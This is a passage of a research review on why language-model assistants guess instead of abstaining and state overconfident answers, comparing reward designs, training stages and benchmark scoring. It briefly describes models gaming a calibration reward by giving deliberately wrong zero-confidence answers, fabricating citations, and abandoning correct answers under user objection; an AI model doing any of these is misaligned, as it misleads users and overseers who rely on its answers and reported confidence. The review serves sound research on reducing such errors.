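The evidence for the direct route is much better, because researchers can train a model twice, change only the reward, and compare the results. To test whether benchmarks influence releases, they would need to know which candidate models a company rejected and why, and companies rarely publish this. Kalai and colleagues show that accuracy-only grading gives developers a reason to prefer models that guess, but not that any developer acted on it.

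### Rewarding only correct answers

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR, has the model write several answers to each question. It then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Suppose that, of eight answers, one is correct, five are wrong and two are abstentions. The table compares an accuracy-only reward with a three-way reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error.

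| Reward | Group average | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-only | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Three-way | −0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Training with the accuracy-only reward discourages each abstention as much as each error and strongly reinforces the lucky guess. The three-way reward encourages abstention on this question, but would have discouraged it if most of the attempted answers had been correct.

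In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, which the models answered from memory.

| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| | Accuracy-only reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
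| | Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None added | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| | Accuracy-only reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | Three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

With the accuracy-only reward, both models gave more right answers and more wrong ones, because they almost stopped abstaining. The two kinds of training differed only in how they scored abstentions, so this is strong evidence that an accuracy-only reward can make models fail to abstain.

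Rewarding accuracy is not the only possible cause. Wei and colleagues also eliminated abstention by fine-tuning both models on correct answers with no reward, a result the demonstration explanation predicts. A further run, which they label RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), left Qwen's abstention rate at about 16% and raised Llama's to about 22%. In this setting, training on accuracy suppressed abstention and training on preferences did not, although other preference data might give a different result.

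In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on competition mathematics problems, rewarding only correct solutions, and then gave them questions that have no answer. Some were word problems with missing information, and others were factual, such as where all aliens are located. Each question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know.

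After training, every model refused less often on all three test sets, and in some cases the refusal rate fell by more than 80%. One Qwen model refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The drop on factual questions matters most for assistants, because it suggests that a habit learned from mathematics can carry over to conversations where answers aren't graded.

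Larger models trained to reason show a similar weakness. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) assembles 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. One example is a question about how much of a drug to give a dog that leaves out the dog's weight. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave definite final answers. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

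Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward is the cause. But both of these reasoning models learned by imitating other models' written reasoning, not from a reward. An accuracy-only reward may have shaped the models they imitated, in which case they copied the habit from those models.

An accuracy-only reward also puts no pressure on stated confidence. A correct answer earns one point whether the model calls it 10% or 100% certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed this by asking the model for a confidence q between 0 and 1 and using the reward

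c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out to p² − (q − p)². The second term disappears when the model states its true probability of being right, and the first grows with p. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and being honest about its chances.

Damani and colleagues trained one version of a Qwen base model with this reward and another with the accuracy-only reward. The questions required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. Accuracy was nearly equal, at 62% and 63%, but calibration error (ECE) was 0.03 with the new reward and 0.37 with the accuracy-only reward. On six other datasets, ECE was 0.21 and 0.46. The base model already had an ECE of 0.53 on the training task, so the accuracy-only reward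 did not create the overconfidence on that task, but it failed to remove it.

### Giving credit for "I don't know"

If accuracy-only rewards suppress abstention, rewarding abstention should restore it. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of their training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The Qwen model whose refusal rate had dropped to 8% then refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems, far more than before any of this training. A Llama model's refusal rate rose from 0% to 79%. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by no more than five percentage points, but by up to ten on one small test.

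The effective share of unanswerable problems varied. A model with 1.5 billion parameters hardly changed at 10% and needed 30%. At 50%, another model's accuracy on solvable problems dropped from about 55% to 45%.

These high refusal rates may overstate what the models learned. One model refused 99% of the unanswerable factual questions, but the researchers did not test any factual questions that have answers, so some of the refusals could reflect a general reluctance to answer anything outside mathematics. The reward also depended on whether a problem had an answer, not on whether the model knew it, and noticing that a problem omits a number is a different skill from noticing that one never learned a fact such as someone's birthday.

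In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the credit for abstaining. They trained two small models on medical entrance exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 point, and "I don't know" earned r points. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the probability of being right is above (1 + r)/2.

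| Credit r for abstaining | Answer only above | Granite 2B abstained | Qwen 4B abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

The first row matches the theory. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so abstaining never beats guessing at that row's credit, and neither model abstained. With more credit, both abstained more. At a credit of 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 27% before training to 10%, but its correct answers also fell, from 65% to 48%. Granite abstained too much, answering no questions at all. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but the overall pattern is hard to attribute to chance.

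On open-ended mathematics, Granite almost never wrote "I don't know" before training, so the algorithm had no abstentions to reinforce, and the trained model never abstained. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on examples, replacing a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know", before applying the reward. This model abstained on 39% of problems, but only 57% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 66% for the version that never abstained. The fine-tuning taught the model to abstain, but either damaged its mathematics or did not teach it when to abstain.

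### The structural rebuttal

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that hallucination is caused by the transformer, the neural network design behind today's assistants, and not by incentives. A transformer must always produce a next token, and it has learned how words relate to each other, not how they relate to the world. Where it has little training text to draw on, it continues with whatever fits the pattern.

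On this view, a low token probability shows that a phrase is unusual, not that the model has recognized a gap in its knowledge, so the model has no basis for deciding when to decline to answer. Better rewards could teach it to write "I don't know" in situations that resemble earlier examples, but not to detect when it doesn't know something.

As evidence, Ackermann and Emanuilov cite their experiments with a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks each answer against a structured database and blocks any it cannot confirm. In tests on American rivers and on philosophers, it blocked every false answer. They conclude that only an external check of this kind can eliminate hallucination.

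A model that has to produce tokens can still abstain, because "I don't know" is itself a string of tokens. The more serious claim is that a model cannot base its abstentions on what it knows, but the training experiments contradict this. Before the three-way reward, Wei and colleagues' Llama model attempted 85% of the questions and got 38% of those right. Afterwards it attempted 52% and got 60% of those right. Its correct answers fell only from 32% of all questions to 31%, whereas they would have fallen to about 19% if it had abstained without regard to what it knew.

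Other evidence is consistent with this. Kang and colleagues' models, described in the demonstration section, learned to say "I don't know" more often as questions became less familiar. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved, yet fail to abstain when it can't. These models seem to have usable information that training has not taught them to act on.

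Architecture also cannot explain why similar systems abstain at such different rates. On the same SimpleQA questions, o4-mini abstained 3% of the time and GPT-5-mini 63%. Most of that gap must come from training or instructions.

The Licensing Oracle would block false answers whatever their cause, so its success does not reveal why they occur. The experiment shows that an external check is enough to stop errors where a complete database exists, but not that it is the only way to reduce them.

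A weaker version of the rebuttal still holds. Training with credit for abstention reduced errors, but when the improved Llama model did answer, it was still wrong 40% of the time. There may also be limits in principle. Ravikumar cites a 2024 theorem about systems that answer consistently however a question is phrased. On certain classes of problem, such a system will hallucinate infinitely often unless it can say "I don't know". The theorem therefore supports training models to abstain and doesn't show that training is futile.

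### Whether penalties for errors have changed released models

If benchmark scores influence which models developers release, benchmarks that penalize errors should eventually lead to models that guess less. One way to test this is with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which has factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

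When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero. According to Ravikumar, three of 36 models had positive scores. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the company then added AA-Omniscience to version 4.0 of its overall index and dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the accuracy-only tests in Kalai and colleagues' survey.

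Scores are now much higher. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that removed questions most models had mastered, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong and leaves roughly 9% unanswered or only partly answered.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

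hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly answered + not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer, so it is a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. For Claude Fable 5.2, it is about 12/21, or 57%, although the model is wrong on only about one question in eight. A model that answered 20% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 15% would also be wrong on 12% of all questions. The rate therefore does not measure how often a user will encounter a false answer.

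By this measure, two of Google's Gemini 4 models are the most restrained, with rates of 4%. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis had listed earlier was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20, but that was on the original question set, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, Google's models seem to have changed a great deal. In Kalai and colleagues' test in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro left only about 1% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered.

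Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 models show two ways to score well when wrong answers are penalized. Replacing a wrong answer with an abstention gains one point, and replacing it with a correct answer gains two. A developer can therefore raise a model's net score by giving it more knowledge, even if the model still guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly.

None of this establishes that the benchmark changed the models. Developers also had customers who complained about invented facts, and they could draw on published training methods such as the three-way reward. Some developers do seem to take error penalties seriously. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a net score that likewise deducts a point for each error. But they also cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example of SimpleQA accuracy used as a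 headline figure.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all improved abstention through training while accuracy-only tests still dominated the leaderboards, so reforming benchmarks may not be necessary. Ravikumar raises this objection to his own position and replies that such training helps when a model can detect its own uncertainty but not when it is confident in a wrong answer, though he calls this a conjecture. If the conjecture is wrong, accuracy-only leaderboards may have been a weaker obstacle to abstention than Kalai and colleagues suggest, and the rewards used in training would matter more.

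## At which training stage overconfidence appears

Each explanation predicts that overconfidence will appear at a particular stage of training. Some developers publish intermediate versions of their models, so researchers can ask each version the same questions and see when confidence rises.

| Explanation | When overconfidence should appear |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | In the base model |
| Confident demonstrations | During SFT |
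| Rater preference | During preference tuning |
| Accuracy-only grading | During RLVR, or through the choice of which model to release |

Comparing training stages cannot test the part of the grading explanation that concerns choosing which model to release, because that choice changes no weights. Such comparisons can test the rest of the explanation, but nearly all the available ones measure answer probability and provide much less evidence about tone.

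### Base models and finished assistants

Much of the early evidence came from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it as showing that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found a similar contrast in Llama 2. The base model was well calibrated on individual paraphrases of a question, while the chat model's answers depended more on the phrasing.

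These comparisons are between a base model and a finished assistant. The assistant has been through both SFT and preference tuning, so the comparisons cannot show which stage caused the overconfidence.

Tests of base models count against the pretraining explanation, at least for answer probabilities. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports more than 650 tests of base models and assistants from several families. Nearly all the base models, whatever their size, were well calibrated when they answered directly. When they first reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident. Their sampled answers varied a good deal, although the most common one was usually right. As the previous sections explained, a base model can assign sensible probabilities to its answers and still state them without hedging.

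The same paper followed one Mistral model through two further stages. The base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the DPO version. This fits the paper's theory, which links calibration to the training loss that pretraining and SFT share. DPO and RLVR use other objectives, so the theory neither predicts calibration after them nor rules it out.

### One model at four stages

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison, testing five base models and their instruction-tuned counterparts on 22,267 factual questions. It defines a confident error as a wrong answer with an average probability per token of at least 95%. In the main comparison, the base models made between 38 and 104 such errors, and the tuned models made between 560 and 2,061.

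They also tested every stage of Tulu 3, a model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1 8B. The answers averaged about three tokens at each stage, so changes in length should have little effect on the results.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
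| RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

Confident errors rose at every stage after pretraining, so the increases that the demonstration, rater and grading explanations predict all appeared. Which stage mattered most depends on whether the increase is measured as a ratio or a count. SFT multiplied the errors by about four, the largest ratio, while DPO added the most errors, 363 of the 789 added after pretraining.

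The difference between the models is smaller in the last column than in the raw counts. The final model made over 13 times as many confident errors as the base model, but it also gave about four times as many confident answers, and most of them were right. The 95% threshold is also less strict than it looks, because it applies to the average probability per token. A three-token answer that averages 95% per token has a probability of about 86% as a whole, so even a well-calibrated model would get some of these answers wrong.

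The results for a second family, built on Mistral 7B, are harder to interpret. Confident errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to the SFT model's habit of answering in full sentences, where ordinary choices of wording lower the average. With a threshold of 80%, the SFT model's rate of confident errors was slightly higher than the base model's, at 6.6% against 6.0%. SFT therefore had at most a modest effect here, whereas it quadrupled the errors in Tulu 3.

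Huang and colleagues also measured how widely each model spread its probability over the possible first tokens of an answer, which avoids the problem of length. The spread narrowed at every stage in both families. But a conversational model's first token is often a word like "The", so a narrow spread may reflect a stock opening more than certainty about the fact.

Confident errors increase with instruction tuning in every version of the paper's comparison, but the size of the increase is less reliable because the paper's tables are inconsistent. The Llama 3.1 base model makes 38 confident errors in the main comparison, 23 in a breakdown by dataset and 63 in the sequence of stages. For Qwen3 8B, tuning multiplies confident errors by 35 in one table and by 10 in another. Mistral's accuracy falls from 52% to 42% after tuning in the main comparison, but in the breakdown it rises on both datasets,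 from 29% to 38% and from 45% to 60%. The base model's overall score of 52% is also impossible if it scored 29% and 45% on the two halves of the test, since the overall score must lie between them.

### How much of the increase depends on the chat format

Assistants receive questions in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's words from the reply. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested tuned models only in this format, so the format might have caused the poor calibration. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving three tuned models the question without the chat format.

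| Model | Base | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, bare question | Share of the increase that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

Without the format, the tuned models still made at least four times as many confident errors as the base models, but for Llama and Qwen, removing it eliminated most of the increase. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that changes to the weights account for most of the overconfidence.

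The base models' prompts also included two worked examples and an instruction to answer with only a name, both of which were missing from the tuned models' prompts in the last condition. Worked examples affect how a model phrases its answer, so they could also affect its average probability per token.

Even the part of the overconfidence that depends on the chat format probably comes from training, because chat markers mean little to a model until it has learned how an assistant replies after them. Tuning may therefore have taught these models to be more certain mainly when they answer as an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a related effect, in which instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when the user supplies it.

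### Invented citations appear earlier

A model's behavior can change at a different training stage from its answer probabilities. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about court cases, scientific papers and medical research to two sizes of Tulu 3 and one of OLMo 2, each at four stages of training. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations did not exist or did not support the claim.

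Fabrication rose steeply from the base models to the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) models, then leveled off. For questions about obscure but real works, the estimated rate was 5% in the base models and 57% at the final stage. Most of the change came before any preference tuning, which favors the demonstration explanation.

But the base models' low rate of invented citations does not mean they were careful, since an answer with no citations can't contain an invented one. Only 5% of the OLMo 2 base model's answers contained any citation, compared with 55% after SFT and 76% in the released version.

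Fabrication also depended on the prompt. When Naboulsi asked for at least two citations, the fabrication rate rose from 34% to 74% in the tuned models and fell from 9% to under 1% in the base models. SFT may have taught the models to follow instructions even when they have no real source to cite. Naboulsi considers this a possible explanation and does not claim to have shown that a reward caused the fabrication.

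### Three training methods on the same data

In an ordinary pipeline, both the data and the training method change from one stage to the next. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) used the same source data to train three copies of Qwen3 4B Instruct on seven tasks, one with SFT, one with DPO and one with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm described in the previous section.

For tasks with fixed options, the researchers measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option relative to the others. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The last column below gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

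| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Right answer has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 78.2% | 0.163 | 80.6% |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 87.9% |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 80.9% |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 78.5% |

SFT greatly improved calibration. Xie and colleagues write that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but expected calibration error (ECE) also fell under both, which they attribute to higher accuracy. Only DPO made confidence a slightly worse guide to which answers were right.

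The SFT and DPO models differ more clearly in how their confidence scores are distributed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Xie and colleagues sorted each model's answers into ten equal groups by confidence. In the second-lowest group, the SFT model was right 75% of the time with an average confidence of 76%, while the DPO model was right 76% of the time with an average confidence that rounds to 100%.

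A simple case shows why the objective could matter. Suppose a model cannot tell a set of yes-or-no questions apart, and "yes" is correct for 75% of them. If q is the probability it gives to "yes", then

SFT loss = −0.75 · log q − 0.25 · log(1 − q)

expected reward = 0.75 · q + 0.25 · (1 − q) = 0.25 + 0.5 · q

The loss is lowest at q = 0.75, which is calibrated, but the reward is highest at q = 1, because saying "yes" every time gets more reward than saying it three times out of four. A penalty for moving away from the starting model can hold q below 1, but Xie and colleagues gave that penalty a weight of only 0.001.

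The preference pairs in this experiment could not teach a model to prefer assertive wording, such as "certainly" over "I think". On the tasks with fixed options, the preferred answer was the correct label and the rejected answer was a random wrong one. For mathematics and trivia, the rejected answer was an empty string, which could teach a model that any answer is better than none.

The starting model had already been through GRPO, and its confidence was close to 0% or 100% on most questions. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can repair calibration after reinforcement learning, but not what DPO or GRPO would do to an initially well-calibrated model. The training data also came from the same tasks as the test questions and included practice at judging whether an answer was correct, so the improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of question.

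### When SFT makes confidence worse

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports less favorable results for SFT. It covers six models, three tasks (translation, reading comprehension and school mathematics) and twelve ways of measuring confidence, for a total of 216 combinations. After SFT, confidence became a worse guide to output quality in 112 combinations and a better one in 104.

Average token probabilities tended to rise with each pass through the training data, whether or not the answers improved. When Llama 3.1 8B trained on reading comprehension, confidence rose without a gain in quality in 45% of the changes from one pass to the next, and rose along with quality in only 8%. In one example, a model correctly answered that lightning can strike twice in the same place, with a confidence score of 0.39. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it answered that lightning never does, with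 a score of 0.70.

The two studies' different measures only partly explain their disagreement. *Confident in a Confidence Score* tests whether confidence ranks better outputs above worse ones, while ECE compares the level of confidence with accuracy. If every score rises by the same amount, ECE can get worse while the ranking stays the same. But SFT improved the ranking in Xie and colleagues' experiment too.

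The starting points probably matter more. Xie and colleagues began with a model that was already extremely confident, so SFT could lower its confidence. Tulu 3's SFT began with a base model that made few confident errors, so its confidence had more room to rise.

Xie and colleagues also trained for only about one and a half passes through their data (1,600 steps), while *Confident in a Confidence Score* tracked some models for ten. The calculation with q assumes that the model cannot tell the questions apart. After enough passes it can recognize each one, and since each comes with a single answer, it can keep lowering its loss by raising that answer's probability toward 100%. It may then assign similarly high probabilities to its answers on new questions.

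Finally, a probability averaged over a whole sentence includes the model's certainty about wording. A model that has learned the expected format but nothing more about the subject will still score higher. SFT on short labels avoids most of this problem.

When a model reasons through a problem, its confidence can be useful at one point in the answer and misleading at another. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained copies of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on the same mathematics problems using different methods. They measured confidence by how strongly the model favored a few options for the next token, both before it began to reason and over the finished solution.

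A single calibration score for the model trained with reinforcement learning would be misleading, because its confidence was worse than chance at predicting success before reasoning but the most useful of the models compared after reasoning. Given one problem it would solve and one it would fail, the model was more confident before reasoning about the one it would solve only 32% of the time, compared with 59% for the original model. To test confidence after reasoning, Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and took a vote. Counting only the most confident tenth of the solutions raised this model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the SFT model's from 59.8% to 54.4%.

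### Sharpening as a rival to all the explanations

Optimization can make a model's probabilities more extreme, regardless of what its training rewards. Researchers call this sharpening. Suppose a model gives three possible answers calibrated probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Cubing these and rescaling them to add up to one gives 78%, 17% and 5%. The answers stay in the same order and the top one is still right half the time, but the model now gives it a probability of 78%.

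A preference for assertive answers should mainly push confidence upward, whereas sharpening pushes it toward both extremes. Xie and colleagues' results show the second pattern. After GRPO, the model was overconfident in some trivia answers and underconfident in others, including a group that it gave almost no chance of being correct, although 44% of them were.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found sharpening in a task that does not involve facts. It asked models to choose at random according to stated probabilities and measured the distance between those probabilities and the models' choices. If a prompt asks for heads half the time and a model gives heads 90% of the time, the distance is 0.4. Instruction tuning increased the average distance by 0.15 for a Llama model, 0.26 for a Mistral model and 0.34 for a Qwen model. In the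 OLMo 2 family, the distance grew at every stage of post-training.

According to its public description, the Mistral model had SFT but no reinforcement learning from human feedback, but its increase was larger than that of the Llama model, which had both. Sharpening therefore does not require raters or a reward, though some kinds of training may produce more of it than others.

DPO has a built-in tendency to sharpen. Let m be β times the model's lead for the preferred answer, where the lead is how much more training has raised the log probability of that answer than that of the rejected one. The loss for the pair is −log σ(m), and its slope is

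slope = −σ(−m)

The slope of the loss is −0.5 when the gap m is 0 and about −0.02 when m is 3.8, but it never reaches zero. When a pair has a single label, training can therefore always reduce the loss a little by widening the gap, regardless of why the rater preferred the answer. If raters disagreed about the pair, the loss would be lowest at a finite gap, which is about 0.20 for the 55–45 split in the rater section.

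Huang and colleagues tested this by training an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B for ten passes on the same preference pairs, using either ordinary DPO or a version that stops widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses once it reaches a ceiling. The ceiling is lower when the starting model is less certain.

| Passes | DPO: accuracy | DPO: confident errors | With ceiling: accuracy | With ceiling: confident errors |
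|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 1,630 | 47.6% | 1,591 |
| 3 | 46.8% | 1,890 | 47.5% | 1,612 |
| 8 | 43.8% | 2,409 | 47.6% | 1,559 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 2,137 | 47.6% | 1,480 |

The preferences stayed the same throughout, so the extra confident errors under ordinary DPO must come from how strongly training optimized for those preferences. The network seems to have kept information about correctness. After ten training passes, a simple classifier reading the model's late activations could separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones about as well as it could in the base model.

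However, the starting model already made 1,615 confident errors, so unlimited DPO accounts for only part of the total. Calibration also worsened even with the ceiling. ECE rose from 0.28 to 0.36 with the ceiling and to 0.41 without it.

Sharpening cannot fully explain overconfidence, because the content of the preferences affects what a model becomes sure of. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues described earlier, DPO made the assistant hedge more when model judges favored hedged answers. Optimization may make probabilities extreme in general, while the preferences determine which reply the model favors: a blunt assertion, a hedged answer or "I don't know".

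### Who chose the preferred answers

Huang and colleagues attribute the rise in confident errors partly to human preferences for assertive answers, but their own experiments are weak evidence for this. The Mistral family's DPO stage and the ten-pass experiment both used UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by AI models rather than people. Huang and colleagues do not say who labeled the pairs for Tulu 3. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, the preferred answers came from answer keys or from the model's own correct solutions.

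An increase in overconfidence during DPO therefore does not show that human raters preferred confident answers. A model judge might have passed on a human preference from its own training, or DPO might have concentrated probability on fewer answers regardless of what the labels rewarded. The increase during RLVR is just as ambiguous, because accuracy-only rewards both discourage abstention, as the previous section showed, and concentrate probability on fewer answers.

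A jump in overconfidence at SFT could have more than one cause. The demonstrations may have contained facts the model didn't know, or their short, uniform format may have made every answer more predictable. Each stage of Tulu 3 also starts from the previous one, so DPO may have strengthened a habit that SFT introduced. The same DPO data might have had less effect on a different SFT model.

None of these comparisons counted hedges. Huang and colleagues told most of their models to reply with only a name, which left no room for "I think". A rise in answer probability therefore does not show that the assistants also sounded surer. The closest evidence about expressed confidence is still Leng and colleagues' comparison of models before and after preference tuning, but it measured numerical scores, not the wording of ordinary replies.

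## Experiments that could separate the causes

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that comparing the stages of a single training pipeline cannot separate each stage's own effect from effects inherited from earlier stages. Researchers can separate them by changing one ingredient and retraining the model with the others unchanged.

### What each explanation predicts

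| Explanation | Intervention | Predicted result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater preference | Balance preference pairs so that hedging does not predict the winner | The assistant hedges more and states lower confidence than with the original pairs | Hedging and stated confidence stay the same |
| Confident demonstrations | Replace demonstrations with "I don't know" where the base model fails | Abstention rises on unfamiliar questions and hardly changes on familiar ones | Abstention stays the same, or rises equally on both |
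| Pretraining text | Vary the share of hedged text in small-scale pretraining, then train all the models identically | Models that saw more hedged text hedge more, even after later training | The difference disappears after later training |
| Accuracy-only grading | Give credit for abstention in RLVR | The model abstains more where it would have been wrong | The model keeps guessing, although it abstained often enough for RLVR to reinforce this |

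Each test can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the explanation, so the details of the interventions matter.

Researchers can balance the pairs mostly by rewriting answers. Suppose each of 1,000 pairs has exactly one hedged answer, and the hedged answer wins 400 times. Moving the hedge from the rejected answer to the preferred one in 100 pairs raises this to 500, so hedging no longer predicts the winner. Dropping pairs could produce the same balance, but it might also change the quality of the preferred answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that this quality affects the result far more than the gap between the two answers does. Balanced pairs remove a penalty on hedging without teaching the assistant when doubt is appropriate, so it should hedge more, but not necessarily in the right places.

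Researchers can check the balance by counting how often the preferred answer has more hedges, which should be about half the time. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of reward models, applied this check and found one dataset in which preferred answers had 37% more hedges. Training a reward model on that dataset raised the correlation between its preferences and the difference in hedges from 0.07 to 0.26. The check should also cover individual phrases. When DPO increased hedging in the experiment by Liang and colleagues, "seems to be" and its variants became 4.1 times as common, but "possibly" became only 1.2 times as common.

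Balanced wording may still not be enough. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports how often Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model gave up a correct answer when the user objected: 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The rate was 35% when the model was trained only on the pairs with preferred answers from a large Qwen model and rejected answers from a small one, and 0.6% when those labels were swapped.

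The preferred answers in the DPO data agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones (5.9% vs. 6.4%). But the large Qwen model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to an objection. The trained model evidently learned to give in from differences too small to notice in any single pair of answers.

An assistant trained on balanced pairs might stay overconfident because a very confident model wrote the preferred answers and the assistant picked up its confidence. Having the same model write both answers in each pair would guard against this. Researchers could also train an assistant with the labels swapped, which should lower its confidence if the original labels raise it in any form.

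The demonstration test needs the control that Kang and colleagues used, in which the same number of "I don't know" answers are placed at random. Without it, a model that has only learned the phrase could be mistaken for one that has learned when to use it. Replacing too many answers can also lower accuracy. When Jha and colleagues used "I don't know" to replace every answer their base model got wrong, the phrase made up about 60% of answers. They think reinforcement learning could not restore the lost accuracy.

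Pretraining is the most expensive factor to vary, but the models that Zucchet and colleagues trained on invented biographies had only about 44 million parameters. Researchers could train models that small several times on each version of the text. They could add hedges to 5%, 20% or 50% of the sentences in such biographies, either at random or concentrated on people whom the text rarely mentions. Only the concentrated hedges could teach a model to hedge more about obscure people.

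*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides a precedent for changing the pretraining text. Adding positive text about AI reduced the rate of misaligned behavior from 34% to 9%, even though all the models then went through the same later training. But a model trained on extra negative text also ended up less misaligned than the baseline. Hedged text could have similarly unexpected effects, so researchers should test the models both before and after later training.

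Results from tiny models may not carry over to ordinary language. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the pretraining mix in an artificial setting, and describes doing the same in natural language as prohibitively expensive at the scale needed for reliable statistics. A cheaper approach is to swap fine-tuning data between existing base models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, using two base models, two instruction datasets and 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how a choice is framed. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. This method can point to pretraining as a cause, but it can't isolate the effect of hedged text because the two base models differed in more than their training text.

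Abstention credit also needs tuning, since too much can stop a small model from answering at all. Rewarding stated confidence carries a subtler risk, which Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyze in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. One of the rewards they study is

reward = c − k · (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. With k = 1, this is the reward that Damani and colleagues used. With k = 2, a model that has a 25% chance of being right and honestly says so earns −0.125 on average. It would earn 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues found that models can learn this kind of trick on realistic datasets. Keeping k at 1 or below removes the incentive.

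### Eight runs on an open pipeline

Researchers need to combine the interventions to learn whether one changes the effect of another. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that answers without reasoning first is a suitable starting point because the data and models for every training stage are public. Testing every combination of two versions each of the demonstrations, preference labels and reward rule would take eight training runs.

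| Run | Demonstrations | Preference labels | RLVR reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | Original | Accuracy-only |
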